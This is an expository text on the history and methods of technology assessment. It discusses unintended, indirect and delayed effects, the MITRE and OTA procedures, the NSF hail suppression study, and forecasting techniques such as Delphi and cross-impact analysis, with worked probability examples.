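Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, argue that people who develop or promote technology use the word "unintended" to avoid responsibility for harms they could foresee. They describe a coffee-shop conversation, a composite of several of their own. A man enthusiastic about "smart cities" describes a control centre that clears traffic out of the way of ambulances. His colleague replies that the system would also make mass surveillance possible, that a single breakdown or attack could spread across the city, and that a fast ambulance is little use to a patient who then waits for hours in hospital. He ends the discussion by answering that there are always unintended consequences.

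He is right that nobody intends the surveillance. But listeners take "unintended" to mean "unforeseen", and people are seldom blamed for what they could not have foreseen. So an ethics board or a legislature will deal with the problem after the city has bought the sensors, even though both speakers can describe it in advance. Parvin and Pollock add that when a side effect turns out well, developers readily take the credit.

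A composite conversation shows how the excuse works but not how often people use it. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that neglect is common too. It reports interviews with 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom had released a system to the public. Nearly all thought it important to consider unintended consequences, but few did. They had no method for it, and academic careers reward quick publication. These researchers were not hiding anything they knew, but they had no grounds to call the effects unforeseeable, since they had not looked. Somebody could have foreseen many such effects with moderate effort, and Do and colleagues include these in their definition of unintended consequences.

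Organizations also conceal side effects. Black expected an organization to know of some side effects of its own programme and to keep quiet about them if an assessment might prevent the programme's approval. An assessor who relies on a technology's promoters will therefore miss some effects that the promoters anticipated.

Going ahead despite a foreseen harm can be justified. The doctor prescribes the painkiller because the relief outweighs the drowsiness. But the doctor also warns the patient, who can refuse the drug, whereas residents of a city full of sensors may not be able to refuse. Parvin and Pollock's charge is strongest when the people who foresaw the harm were not the ones who would suffer it. Opponents of regulation can also use the phrase to predict that a law will backfire, and *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (Faust, 2025) classes it as neoliberal rhetoric.

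### Indirect

Coates's television chain has six orders of effect, with five links between them. Each link is a separate claim about how people behave, and any of them could be wrong.

| Cause | Effect | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People have entertainment at home | They go to clubs and bars less | The people who watch most may have stayed in anyway |
| They go out less | Neighbours know each other less well | Neighbours may still meet at work, school or church |
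| Neighbours know each other less well | They find it hard to act together and feel isolated | A union or parish may bring them together |
| They feel isolated | Family members rely on one another for most psychological needs | People may keep friends who live further away |
| Spouses rely heavily on each other | Frustration leads some of them to divorce | Couples may cope, or may stay together unhappily |

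Confidence in the result falls along the chain, even when every link is plausible. Suppose an assessor thinks each effect has a probability of 0.7, given that all the earlier ones have occurred. The probability that the whole chain runs from home entertainment to divorce is then

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

If each link has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole chain is 0.59, and if each has a probability of 0.5, it is 0.03. Coates gave no probabilities, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly uncertainty compounds. Similarly, if 1,000 families buy a television and 70% at each stage go on to the next, about 170 reach the last stage.

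The figure of 0.17 is the probability of only one route from television to divorce. Divorce has many other causes, and television could contribute to it in other ways. Coates's third step already branches, because people who watch television also depend less on others for entertainment. If two independent routes each had a probability of 0.17, the chance that at least one of them operated would be about 0.31. Finding another route raises the estimated probability of the outcome, even though each link added to a chain lowers it. An assessor who follows a single chain may therefore underestimate the probability of a remote effect.

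The order of an effect also depends on how many steps the analyst divides the chain into. Coates could have added a step in which the clubs lose members and close, which would have made divorce a seventh-order effect, or combined the third and fourth steps, which would have made it fifth-order. "Sixth-order" therefore describes the analysis more than the effect, and comparing the orders of effects in two studies means little.

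The probability of the outcome should stay the same however finely the chain is cut. If the assessor divides each link into two equal parts, each part needs a probability of about 0.84, the square root of 0.7, to keep the total at 0.17. Someone who went on assigning 0.7 to all ten parts would arrive at 0.03. A simple check is to estimate the probability of the last effect directly from the first and compare the two answers. (Researchers have since tested parts of the television chain statistically.)

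Even the line between direct and indirect effects requires a convention, because a pathologist could divide the path from an asbestos fibre to a tumour into a dozen steps. One workable rule is to count a new step only where different people act or where the effect passes into a different part of the environment. Under this rule, asbestos directly harms the person who inhales it, because everything after inhalation happens in one body. DDT harms hawks indirectly, because it reaches them through the animals they eat.

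### Do technologies have consequences at all?

The German Reference Centre makes the more basic objection that technology, strictly speaking, has no consequences, and that what people call its consequences come from human decisions and actions. For example, a television set cannot keep anyone at home, because companies decide what to broadcast and when, and families decide whether to watch.

According to a history of the field published by United Nations University, a technology's effects depend on supporting institutions and other technologies, which differ between countries, as they do in television broadcasting. Early assessors instead described a machine and then listed its effects on society, as if causes ran in one direction only. Merton had allowed for this dependence in 1936. In a passage that Parvin and Pollock quote, he limits the consequences of an action to what would not have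 happened without it, but adds that in practice they also depend on the conditions in which people act. In the coffee shop conversation, for example, how much the ambulance's speed helps depends on the queue at the hospital.

Given this objection, an assessor should note whose choices each link in a chain depends on, and under what arrangements. "Television reduces evenings out" then becomes a claim about a country with a certain evening schedule and a certain number of bars. The claim is narrower, but it reveals more ways to change the outcome, because a government can alter a broadcasting licence more easily than it can remove televisions from homes. The appendix to the National Academies' 1969 report accepted that an assessment could begin with such arrangements, and gave medical insurance and community-antenna television as examples.

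The objection is weaker where few choices remain. Every link in the television chain is something people do and might do differently, but once a farmer has sprayed DDT, it can build up in a food chain without any further decisions. Many individual choices can also add up to a predictable total, which is why shops can order stock in advance. "The effects of television" is acceptable shorthand if the study defines it.

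### Delayed

People call an effect delayed for several different reasons. Asbestos is a case of latency, a wait between exposure and harm in the same person. The United Nations University history calls such substances a "time bomb". Many workers breathed the dust during the Second World War and fell fatally ill only decades later, often after 30 years or more, so a lack of illness in the early decades is no evidence of safety. The number of new cases in a given year depends on how many people breathed the dust a generation earlier. If the latency is 30 years and a factory cleans its air in 1975, new cases can appear among its former workers until about 2005.

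DDT and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, caused serious harm only when people used very large amounts. The army first used DDT against the lice that carry typhus, and the United Nations University history repeats an estimate that the chemical saved nearly half a billion lives. It seemed harmless in those quantities, but farmers then sprayed far more of it, and hardly anyone had foreseen how fast its use would grow. CFCs were attractive because they did not burn, react or poison anyone. The first tonne presumably destroyed some ozone, but too little to matter. A pilot project gives false reassurance about such effects because the harm is negligible at that scale.

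Slow diffusion is different, because early users may feel the effect at once. The first family on a street to own a television could have stopped going out that week, but society changed only as millions of other families bought sets. Andrews explains that adoption often takes longer than a simple comparison of products suggests, because people have to learn new routines and attach new meanings to things. The driver of an electric car, for example, has to plan around its range, and may have to give up the idea that a rugged truck needs a large engine. An assessor can sometimes study this kind of delayed effect early by watching the first users, although those users may not be typical.

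Late detection means that the effect is already there but nobody has noticed it or found its cause. People in Los Angeles could see their smog, but chemists didn't show until the early 1950s that sunlight acting on car exhaust produced most of it. Other effects could not be detected until instruments improved.

The history of CFCs, as Andrews dates it, combines several of these delays. Research began in 1928, the first patents followed by 1930, and large-scale production grew from the late 1930s. Scientists confirmed in 1931 that the ozone layer existed, and by 1934 they knew that it protects living things from ultraviolet light. By 1971 they could measure CFCs in the air everywhere. But the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not propose that the gases were destroying ozone until 1974, more than 40 years after the patents. Andrews dates the confirmation to 1975, though British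 scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, using measurements that had begun in 1957. Governments agreed on a treaty in 1987.

The years between the hypothesis and the treaty were a delay in the response, which resembles Ogburn's cultural lag more than a delayed effect. The harm continued after the treaty because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and a somewhat smaller ozone hole still forms. With delays this long, the benefits and harms also fall on different people. Many of those exposed to the extra ultraviolet light were not yet born in 1950, when CFCs were already keeping food cold in refrigerators.

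### Six hard cases

The following cases come from several of these works, with the classification added here. "Soon" means within a few years.

| Effect | Intended? | Direct? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upstream dam deprives people downstream of water | No, but easy to foresee | Yes | Soon |
| Asbestos gives workers cancer | No | Yes | After decades |
| Fluoride in drinking water reduces tooth decay | Yes | Yes | After years of drinking it |
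| Job training lowers the cost of welfare | Yes, for some sponsors | No, people must first find jobs | Soon |
| More patients die after a hospital computerizes doctors' orders | No | No, it works through staff routines | Soon |
| DDT thins hawks' eggshells | No | No, it works through the food chain | After years |

The three properties are independent, so an effect that has one may or may not have another. The dam and asbestos, for example, differ only in timing. Asbestos and fluoride differ in intention, and asbestos and DDT differ in directness.

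Some of the entries are debatable. Black calls the welfare savings an indirect, second-order consequence, but also says that planners of the programme would definitely consider them. A legislator who votes for job training to save money intends the saving, while the instructor may never think of it.

The hospital had introduced its ordering system to reduce medical errors. A study that Andrews quotes found a significant rise in deaths afterwards and attributed it to how the system worked in real conditions. Someone who regards the software and the staff's routines as one technology would call this effect direct.

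The labels apply to effects rather than technologies, as fluoridation shows. Metlay recalls that its opponents did not object to healthy teeth. They feared that fluoridation would eventually lead to socialized medicine, which would have been an indirect and delayed effect of the same technology.

### Did economists leave these effects out?

Porter's comment on the three adjectives, that economic analyses had traditionally left such impacts out, is wrong as an account of economic theory. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economics, describes how John Locke opposed a 1692 bill to lower the maximum interest rate from 6% to 4%. The bill's sponsors wanted to help borrowers, but Locke argued that people would evade the law at borrowers' expense, and that where they obeyed it there would be less credit. He had predicted an unintended and indirect effect.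 The French economist Frédéric Bastiat, whom Econlib also quotes, thought the difference between a good economist and a bad one was that the good one takes account of effects that are not yet visible.

Economists have more recent tools for such effects. One is the rebound effect. For example, a family that saves money with a more efficient heater spends some of it on more heat, which cancels part of the energy saving. The theory of externalities deals with harm to third parties. Investment analysis counts future costs, although discounting can make distant ones look very small.

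Porter's claim about practice is better supported. Clarke notes that companies use net present value calculations and risk assessments to judge whether their projects will be profitable for them. The United Nations University history gives a similar account of the industrial revolution, when entrepreneurs examined whether an invention would work and sell, and society bore most of the unforeseen costs. Black, himself an economist, admitted that model builders simplify by focusing on the main relationships and leaving out second-order effects. Nobody then collects data on those effects, which makes them harder to include in later models.

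These omissions all depend on who decides and who bears the effects. Harvey Brooks, who had chaired the Academy of Sciences panel, wrote in *The Assessment of Technology* (1970) that decision makers tend to ignore consequences for parts of society that have no voice in the decision. Black's dam fits this explanation and contradicts Porter's. Its effect on the people downstream was direct, quick and obvious, yet a mill owner upstream had little reason to consider it until the law of water rights gave those people a claim. If Atkeson was right about liability, a company that expects to be sued will study even a delayed and indirect effect. Porter's description would be more accurate if it referred to effects that the people paying for the analysis did not have to bear.

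### What follows for the assessor

To find unintended effects, an assessor has to look beyond the promoters' plans. Black proposed collecting suggestions from all kinds of people, including some who had never thought about the subject. Staff would record and classify each suggestion, quickly dismiss the trivial or impossible ones, and keep the rest for serious study. Black expected the number of new ideas to level off as suggestions came in, which would tell the team roughly when to stop. But even many suggestions will not reveal what an assumption hides if everyone making them shares it. In 1945, nobody a team might have asked knew that DDT could thin birds' eggshells.

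An assessment that claims an indirect effect should write out the causal chain behind it, with the evidence for each link and the choices that link depends on, so that readers can see where the chain is weakest. Without such chains, readers of a list of remote effects have no reason to take one more seriously than another.

For delayed effects, the assessor has to choose a time horizon that suits the kind of delay. It must cover the latency of a disease, or the years a product needs to reach a harmful scale. Where the worry is late detection, regular measurement after people start using the technology helps more than a longer forecast. Andrews recommends such monitoring where somebody already suspects a particular harm, since a monitoring team has to know what to measure. Monitoring illness would still have been slow to reveal the danger of asbestos. A 1945 study with a ten-year horizon could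 have been correct about everything up to 1955 and still have missed most of the cancers that wartime exposure caused.

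## How an assessment was carried out in the 1970s

In 1971, Black listed the difficulties of tracing a programme's indirect effects. Assessors had to predict side effects when people barely understood the main ones. They needed to know about causal links that nobody had studied because nobody had thought them important. Even where researchers knew that one thing affected another, they often couldn't tell by how much, because statistical agencies had not collected the figures. Sponsors seldom stated clearly what a programme was for or how to judge its side effects, so two people could accept the same forecast and disagree about whether the predicted effects were good.

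Black thought that scientists had an understandable reason to avoid technology assessment, because they build their reputations on problems they can solve. He described it as the kind of dissertation topic that graduate students suggest and their professors talk them out of.

Written procedures gave a team a list of questions and an order for answering them, so readers could see which questions the team had skipped. The procedures could not, however, supply the missing data.

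### Seven steps, then ten

In May 1970 the White House Office of Science and Technology and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research company, began a jointly funded project to develop a general method. Martin Jones of MITRE wrote the method, and his colleagues did pilot studies of car emission controls, industrial enzymes, sea farming and household sewage. *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (O'Neill, 1971) reported a fifth pilot study, on computer networks, which MITRE funded alone.

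Nine years later, Alan Porter, Frederick Rossini and colleagues proposed a ten-step version, which the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* reprints. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| MITRE, 1971 | Porter, Rossini and colleagues, 1980 |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the assessment task | 1. Problem definition |
| 2. Describe relevant technologies | 4. Technology description; 5. Technology forecast |
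| 3. Develop state-of-society assumptions | 2. Societal context description; 3. Societal context forecast |
| 4. Identify impact areas | 6. Impact identification |
| 5. Conduct preliminary impact analysis | 7. Impact analysis |
| No separate step | 8. Impact evaluation |
| 6. Identify possible action options | 9. Policy analysis |
| 7. Revise and complete impact analysis | No separate step, but teams may repeat any step |
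| No separate step | 10. Communication of results |

In MITRE's method, the team estimates impacts twice, first assuming that nobody intervenes and then for each possible action. In the computer study, O'Neill collected 70 projected impacts from a dozen publications and worked through one of them, the threat to privacy. He expected serious abuse of citizens' rights unless somebody developed safeguards, and suggested monitoring, research, legislation and education. A full study would then have compared a future with these safeguards to one without them, but O'Neill had only six person-months, enough to lay the groundwork.

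The MITRE staff wrote the method and the pilots at the same time, so the pilots illustrate the method more than they test it. MITRE also warned readers not to base policy on the pilots. Planners at Bell Canada nevertheless used the method for a study of their own, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of its 1976 hearings.

The ten-step version makes impact evaluation a separate stage, after impact identification and impact analysis. For the supersonic transport, the team first identifies what might result, such as a sonic boom. In impact analysis, it estimates how strong the boom will be, how many people will hear it and how likely they are to complain. In impact evaluation, it asks whether faster flights are worth that much disturbance. Measurements can settle much of the analysis, but the evaluation also depends on what people value, so a team that combines the two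 stages can present a preference as a finding.

A team may return to earlier steps. If the designers respond to the evaluation by limiting supersonic flight to routes over the sea, the team must describe the changed technology and estimate its impacts again. Teams may also shorten or skip a step.

### Choosing what to assess

An assessment can find only the effects that fall within the scope its team sets. The National Academy of Engineering's 1969 trial on teaching aids covered only universities and colleges, because most of the task force came from higher education. The trial therefore could not have found any effects on young children.

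The United Nations University history of the field distinguishes five types of assessment, mainly by how widely the team defines its subject.

| Type | What the team studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Project assessment | One planned installation or prototype | An oil pipeline |
| Generic technology assessment | A class of technology, wherever people use it | A new design of nuclear reactor |
| Problem assessment | A need, and the various ways of meeting it | Future air travel |
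| Policy assessment | A goal, giving equal attention to non-technical measures | Electricity prices that reduce demand, as an alternative to new power plants |
| Global problématique | A cluster of linked problems affecting the whole world | World energy supply |

By "technology assessment" people usually mean the generic type, but only a small proportion of reports by OTA and similar agencies fit it. The choice of type can change the answer. In a generic assessment of the supersonic transport, the team would study the effects of that aircraft. In a problem assessment, it would ask how people are going to travel, and might find that better trains or slower aircraft would serve them equally well. Policy assessors are also more likely to notice that suppressing a technology has side effects.

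### Checklists and impact trees

The MITRE teams looked for indirect effects using checklists under six headings: values, environment, demography, economics, social matters and institutions. An analyst took one expected change and asked whether it would alter anything under each heading. The analyst then repeated the process for each effect identified, producing a branching diagram called an impact tree.

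Jones (1972), in *Generating Social Impact Scenarios*, drew such a tree for a proposal to raise the compulsory retirement age of federal civil servants from 70 to 75. He thought the procedure was the same for a law as for a machine. More old people would be at work, so more heart attacks would happen in offices and on public transport, and cities would face pressure to provide better emergency care. Bus makers might have to lower the step. Some people with lung disease would stay in northern cities instead of retiring to Arizona, and would demand cleaner air. Someone drafting a pension rule would probably not think of air pollution without a heading for the environment.

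Each link in the tree has four labels: a probability, a plus or minus sign for an increase or decrease, a strength (weak, moderate or strong), and a time range in months. For instance, one link is labelled 0.9, plus, moderate and 1–12 months. The sign does not indicate whether the change is good.

The probabilities multiply along a branch, as in Coates's television chain, but the delays add, because each time range is measured from the previous event. If three successive links each take 13 to 24 months, the last effect arrives after 39 to 72 months.

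Jones admitted that the tree was too simple. It had 11 links, all running one way, while a realistic tree might need 100 or more. He also had no good source for the numbers. When he lacked historical ratios, he was willing to use an expert's guess, and thought a gerontologist's estimate could be better than an old report from another country. The labels let a critic dispute one number without rejecting the whole tree, though they did not solve Black's problem of missing data.

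An earlier MITRE example had no numbers. It linked the introduction of man-made fabrics to falling cotton sales, then to unemployment among black farm workers in the South, their migration north, financial crises in northern cities, and finally the election of black officials there. Each step is plausible, but man-made fabrics were only one of several causes. The mechanical cotton picker also put farm workers out of work, as Ogburn's committee had expected in 1937, and large-scale migration had begun before synthetic fabrics were common.

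The National Academy of Sciences panel had suggested a partial remedy in 1969, which was to start from the place or person affected and work back to the causes. A team might choose an estuary and ask how waste disposal, recreation and new highways would affect it, or list all the trace elements a person is exposed to in a lifetime and study their combined effect. The panel doubted that studies of individuals would be focused enough to guide public decisions, and most assessors continued to start from a technology.

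### The National Science Foundation's programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for most of the large assessments of the decade through a programme called Research Applied to National Needs. It issued calls for proposals and gave the work to universities and research companies. By one count from 1977, sponsors had funded about 50 comprehensive assessments in five years. OTA, other federal agencies and a few private organizations paid for those the NSF did not fund. Subjects included solar energy, earthquake prediction, integrated hog farming and a society without cash or cheques. *The impacts of snow enhancement* (Weisbecker, 1974), an assessment of cloud seeding to increase winter snow in the Upper Colorado River Basin, is more than 600 pages long.

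*Energy under the oceans* (Kash, 1973), a study of offshore oil and gas by a team at the University of Oklahoma, was the programme's best-documented success. At least eight federal agencies used it, including the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency, as did several committees of both houses of Congress. When it appeared, it was the only comprehensive and impartial study to cover both the drilling technology and the government's rules for it.

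### Hail suppression, 1974–1977

In the autumn of 1974 the NSF asked for bids to assess hail suppression. Since the late 1940s farmers and scientists had tried to prevent hail by seeding storm clouds with silver iodide, whose crystals resemble ice. In theory the extra particles compete for the cloud's water, so that no hailstone grows large. Some people believed seeding had reduced hail by 20 to 30%, while others believed it did nothing, caused droughts or made the hail worse. The NSF wanted to know how the technology would affect society if it worked and people used it widely, and what the government should do about it.

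In *Hail Suppression*, Changnon, Davis and colleagues (1977) describe how they organized their assessment. The 13 authors worked in several states and included meteorologists, agricultural economists, sociologists and a lawyer. Jones, by then at the Impact Assessment Institute, advised them on method. They had $350,500 and 18 months, starting in August 1975. Jones urged them to draft the final report almost at once, which the others thought impossible. The early draft exposed gaps in the research plan and left time for outside experts to criticize later versions.

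No working technology for suppressing hail existed, so the team defined three possible ones. *Hail Suppression and Society* (Farhar, Changnon and colleagues, 1977) summarizes the results for general readers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed progress | Major breakthrough by 1995 | Moderate advances | Modest advances after 1985 |
| Reduction in hail damage in the West by 1995 | Up to 80% | About 50% | 30% |
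| Annual saving in farm costs, 1995 | $493 million | $263 million | A loss of $2 million |
| Present value of benefits | $2,840 million | $1,716 million | −$8 million |
| Present value of research and related costs | $194 million | $103 million | $21 million |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 14.6 | 16.6 | −0.4 |

To forecast who would use each version, the team scored every crop-growing region on seven factors, including farmers' likely profits, state law and conflicts between growers who need different weather. It predicted adoption wherever a region's total score passed a threshold based on past adoption. Under Model 1, most users would be on the Great Plains, with none in the Midwest or on the East Coast. The economists put these forecasts into a computer model of national agriculture. The team then sorted the impacts in a table by kind (such as economic, political or social) and by whether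 they fell on individuals, communities, states or the nation.

Several important effects were indirect. Farmers who suppressed hail would harvest more, which would eventually lower crop prices. Consumers would gain a little, but farmers who grew the same crops elsewhere would get the lower price without the larger harvest. According to the summary, their land would lose about 10% of its value, although elsewhere the summary calls the loss slight.

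Rain mattered at least as much as hail. Under Model 1, seeding would increase rainfall by 16% as well as preventing hail, and the same heavy rain could nourish one farmer's crops and ruin a neighbour's cut hay. The neighbour would have trouble getting compensation. Cloud seeders had won 11 of the 13 major weather modification lawsuits decided by the courts, because plaintiffs generally could not prove that seeding had caused their losses. The team recommended a separate national assessment of rainfall modification.

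The team preferred Model 1, although Model 2 had the higher ratio of benefits to costs. Moving from Model 2 to Model 1 would add $91 million in costs and $1,124 million in benefits, a ratio of 12.3. These figures do not account for the risk that the research would fail. Even with a 7% chance of success (194 ÷ 2,840), however, Model 1 would have been worth funding, provided that a failure cost no more than the research itself.

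More seriously, the team's models left out any effects on rain or hail outside the seeded area, because nobody knew whether seeding had any. The results therefore include effects on downwind farmers only through crop prices and land values, though changes in their own weather might have mattered more to them.

In November 1976 the team held two workshops where farmers, insurers, cloud-seeding companies and officials helped choose the findings for the summary. Both reports came out in 1977, too early to record any effect on policy. The work on the national economic model became Jon van Blokland's doctoral dissertation, a counterexample to what Black's professors had said. By 1995, controlled experiments had still not confirmed an 80% reduction in hail. However, the team had explicitly offered its models as conditions, not predictions, which was honest but makes the forecasts very difficult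 to check.

### The routine at the Office of Technology Assessment

The NSF's teams wrote for anyone who might be interested, whereas OTA worked for congressional committees. According to its annual report for 1975 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1976), a committee chairman could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also propose one. The office received 73 requests in its first two years and issued 14 final reports in 1975, so the board had to choose which studies to pursue.

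The criteria included whether an impact was irreversible, how soon it would come, how the costs and benefits would be distributed, and whether Congress was likely to act. These could conflict, because concern about irreversible harm is a reason to look far ahead, but Congress is more likely to act on a problem that voters already notice.

After the board approved a study, OTA appointed an advisory panel. According to the United Nations University history, the panel usually consisted of 20 to 30 experts and members of the public with different political views. Panel members commented on drafts but were not responsible for the final text. The staff did about half of the research and commissioned the rest from outside consultants, whose conclusions the staff could reject. Most of this research consisted of reading, interviewing and combining existing knowledge.

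Near the end of an assessment, OTA sent drafts to outside reviewers, sometimes to 100 or more people. It asked them to keep the drafts confidential, but some did not. The leaks were often useful because they alerted the director to mistakes and political trouble before publication. The committee that had requested the assessment saw the results first. OTA then published a one-page summary, a longer summary of about 50 pages and the full report.

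OTA's reports ended with options for Congress, usually some for cautious members and some for those who wanted to act. The staff eliminated the options that the evidence could not support and left Congress to choose among the rest. Some members found this frustrating, but it let both parties use the reports. In a Senate debate on whether the government should drill exploratory oil wells offshore, for example, supporters and opponents both cited OTA's work.

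OTA also took some credit after Congress restored research money for automated guideway transit, in which driverless vehicles run on their own tracks. OTA made this claim in its annual report, which also contained its budget request. The claim is fair evidence that people read the assessments, but not that the forecasts were right.

### Retrospective assessment

Assessors in the 1970s had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because the effects they forecast lay years or decades ahead. Retrospective assessment, which used case studies of past technologies, offered a quicker way to learn. The Academy of Sciences panel had abandoned case studies in 1969, but historians revived them with NSF support. In 1977 Joel Tarr, a historian at Carnegie-Mellon University, edited a volume on the method, *Retrospective Technology Assessment*.

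The researcher picks an old technology and a date early in its spread, collects what people knew and predicted at that date, and compares this with what happened. The effects fall into three groups: those that someone predicted at the time, those that nobody mentioned although people knew enough to foresee them, and those that depended on facts nobody had yet discovered.

Tarr studied water supply and sewage in American cities. Nineteenth-century cities piped water into houses, and many households then installed flush toilets. The waste water flooded cesspools built for much smaller amounts. This was easy to predict, since water that enters a house also has to leave it. Cities responded by building sewers that emptied into rivers, and typhoid spread to towns downstream that drank from the same rivers. That was harder to foresee, because many engineers believed that running water purified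 itself, and bacteriologists didn't identify the typhoid organism until 1880.

Hindsight can distort such studies. A researcher who knows the outcome may find the one letter to a newspaper that predicted it and overlook dozens of warnings that proved wrong. A fair test has to count these false alarms too, since an assessor at the time could not easily have distinguished them from the correct prediction.

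With that caution, a study like Tarr's can show which failures a better procedure might have prevented. A checklist might have led a waterworks engineer to ask where the water would go, but it could not have revealed an undiscovered bacterium.

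## Modelling indirect and delayed effects, 1966–1980

In Jones's impact tree, every link ran one way, but real effects often feed back into their causes. New roads encourage developers to build suburbs, whose residents buy cars and then ask for more roads. From the mid-1960s, forecasters and engineers developed several methods for calculating the effects of such loops and of delays. They did not design most of these methods for technology assessment, and all of them existed before Coates published his definition in 1976. Assessors seldom used them, according to a survey cited in the United Nations University history.

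| Technique | Origin | What the analyst supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Military forecasting, 1950s | Experts' opinions | A group estimate and its spread |
| Cross-impact analysis | A forecasting game, 1966 | Probabilities of events, singly and in pairs | Revised probabilities |
| Input-output analysis | Economics, 1930s | Purchases between industries | Direct and indirect output combined |
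| Structural analysis (MICMAC) | French futures research, early 1970s | Judgements about which factors affect which | A ranking of factors by influence |
| KSIM | Forecasting, 1972 | Starting levels and impact scores | Curves over time |
| System dynamics | Control engineering and management, 1950s | Stocks, flows and delays | Curves over time |

### Delphi

Many of these calculations needed figures that nobody had measured, such as the probability that a law would pass within ten years. Analysts usually asked experts for estimates, and the RAND Corporation developed a procedure for this called Delphi. The experts answer a questionnaire and give their reasons. Their answers are anonymous, so a famous professor's guess carries no extra weight. An organizer sends everyone a summary, and they may then revise their answers. The rounds can continue until the answers stop changing, and the organizer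 often takes the median as the result.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported RAND's experiments with the procedure. The subjects answered factual questions whose answers the researchers already knew. More often than not, anonymous feedback made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. Forecasts are harder to test because nobody can look up the answer. A panel may also converge only because its members moved towards the median they were shown.

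The choice of experts can also affect a Delphi study's results. Day's *Delphi Research in Corporate Environment* describes several studies run by the telephone company Bell Canada. For one on services such as shopping from home, the planners could not agree on who the experts were, so they set up two panels, one of housewives and one of researchers and planners. Both panels expected people to order dry groceries remotely, but the housewives expected them to order a wider range of other goods as well. The second round changed few opinions. People now buy all these goods online, so the housewives' forecast was more accurate.

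Day also identified an indirect effect from the written comments. Shopping was a social activity for many housewives, and Day concluded that they would need other ways to meet people if they shopped from home. Day could not have learned this from the statistics on which goods people would buy.

### Cross-impact analysis

Delphi panels usually estimated each event separately. Theodore Gordon, a forecaster, and Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, wanted to use opinions about how events affect one another, and first tried this in a game called Future. Gordon recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies. Each card described a future event and its probability, and a player rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, the player turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events.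 Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but investing in another event that made it more likely might work better.

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program. If an event has probability P and another event occurs that affects it, one can write their rule for the new probability as

P′ = P + s × (T − t)/T × P(1 − P)

Here s is the strength of the influence, from −1 (strongly discouraging) to +1 (strongly encouraging). T is the number of years the forecast covers, and t is the year in which the other event occurs. Suppose an event has a 0.5 probability of happening within 20 years, and s is 0.8. If the other event occurs in year 5, the probability rises to 0.65. If it occurs in year 18, the probability rises only to 0.52, because the influence has little time left to work.

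The factor P(1 − P) keeps the result between 0 and 1, but it also limits how far a probability can move. A probability of 0.05 can never rise above 0.0975 in one step, however strong the influence. Selwyn Enzer, then at the Institute for the Future, criticized this restriction. Under this rule, an assessor could not show one breakthrough making an unlikely technology almost certain. The original program also changed no probabilities when an event failed to occur, although this can matter as much as the event occurring.

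Gordon and Hayward tested the program on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. They supplied all the estimates themselves. Among the future means of transport, fast underground trains had the largest increase in probability when the program accounted for the effects of other events. The trial showed how the program worked with a set of opinions, but could not show whether those opinions were sound.

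Later versions used odds, which are P/(1 − P). In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a probability of 0.25, or odds of 0.33. Experts think that a second event would raise the probability to 0.60, or odds of 1.5, so the program multiplies the odds by 4.5 whenever the second event occurs. Using odds made large changes in probability possible. For example, an influence that multiplies the odds by 100 raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.84.

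The program picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it occurs. It then adjusts the odds of all the events it has not yet decided, and continues until none are left. This is one play. After perhaps 1,000 plays, the share of plays in which an event occurred becomes its new probability. (Statisticians call this kind of repeated random trial a Monte Carlo simulation.)

### Checking the probabilities

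The experts' answers have to be consistent with one another. For any two events A and B,

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

where P(B|A) is the probability of B given that A occurs. Suppose a panel gives a probability of 0.4 to a successful field trial of hail suppression (A) and 0.3 to a new federal law on cloud seeding (B). It also thinks that the law would have a probability of 0.6 if the trial succeeded. Then

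0.3 = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × P(B|not A)

so the probability of the law without a successful trial must be 0.1. If the panel had answered 0.8 instead of 0.6, the first term alone would be 0.32, which is already more than 0.3. The probability of the law without a successful trial would then have to be negative, which is impossible. The highest answer consistent with the first two is P(B)/P(A), or 0.75.

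There can also be a lower limit. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.6, so they must occur together in at least 10 of every 100 possible futures. The probability of the first given the second must therefore lie between 0.17 and 0.83. When an answer fell outside the limits, Gordon left the panel to decide which of its estimates to change. He thought people learned from doing this, and that this learning was one of the method's main benefits.

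In practice, analysts did not always insist on consistency. Mulder's course reader *Technology & the Future* reprints a worked example about fax machines from a 1991 textbook by Porter and colleagues. They give higher taxes or costs on fax transmission a probability of 0.70 and a replacement technology a probability of 0.60. If taxes or costs rise, the probability of a replacement becomes 0.90, although the highest consistent value is 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. Porter and colleagues accept such answers if the experts have good reasons for them, and rely on the simulation to produce a consistent set. It is then hard to tell how much a probability changed because events affect one another and how much because the original answers contradicted each other.

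The experts may have had a different question in mind. In the equation, P(B|A) covers every future in which A occurs, whatever the order of events, including those in which Congress passes the law first and the law pays for the trial. An expert asked about the law "if the trial succeeds" will probably imagine the trial coming first. An answer of 0.8 could be a reasonable opinion about that sequence and still fail the test. Analysts who want opinions about causes should ask about the order of events explicitly, but they then cannot apply the equation in this simple form.

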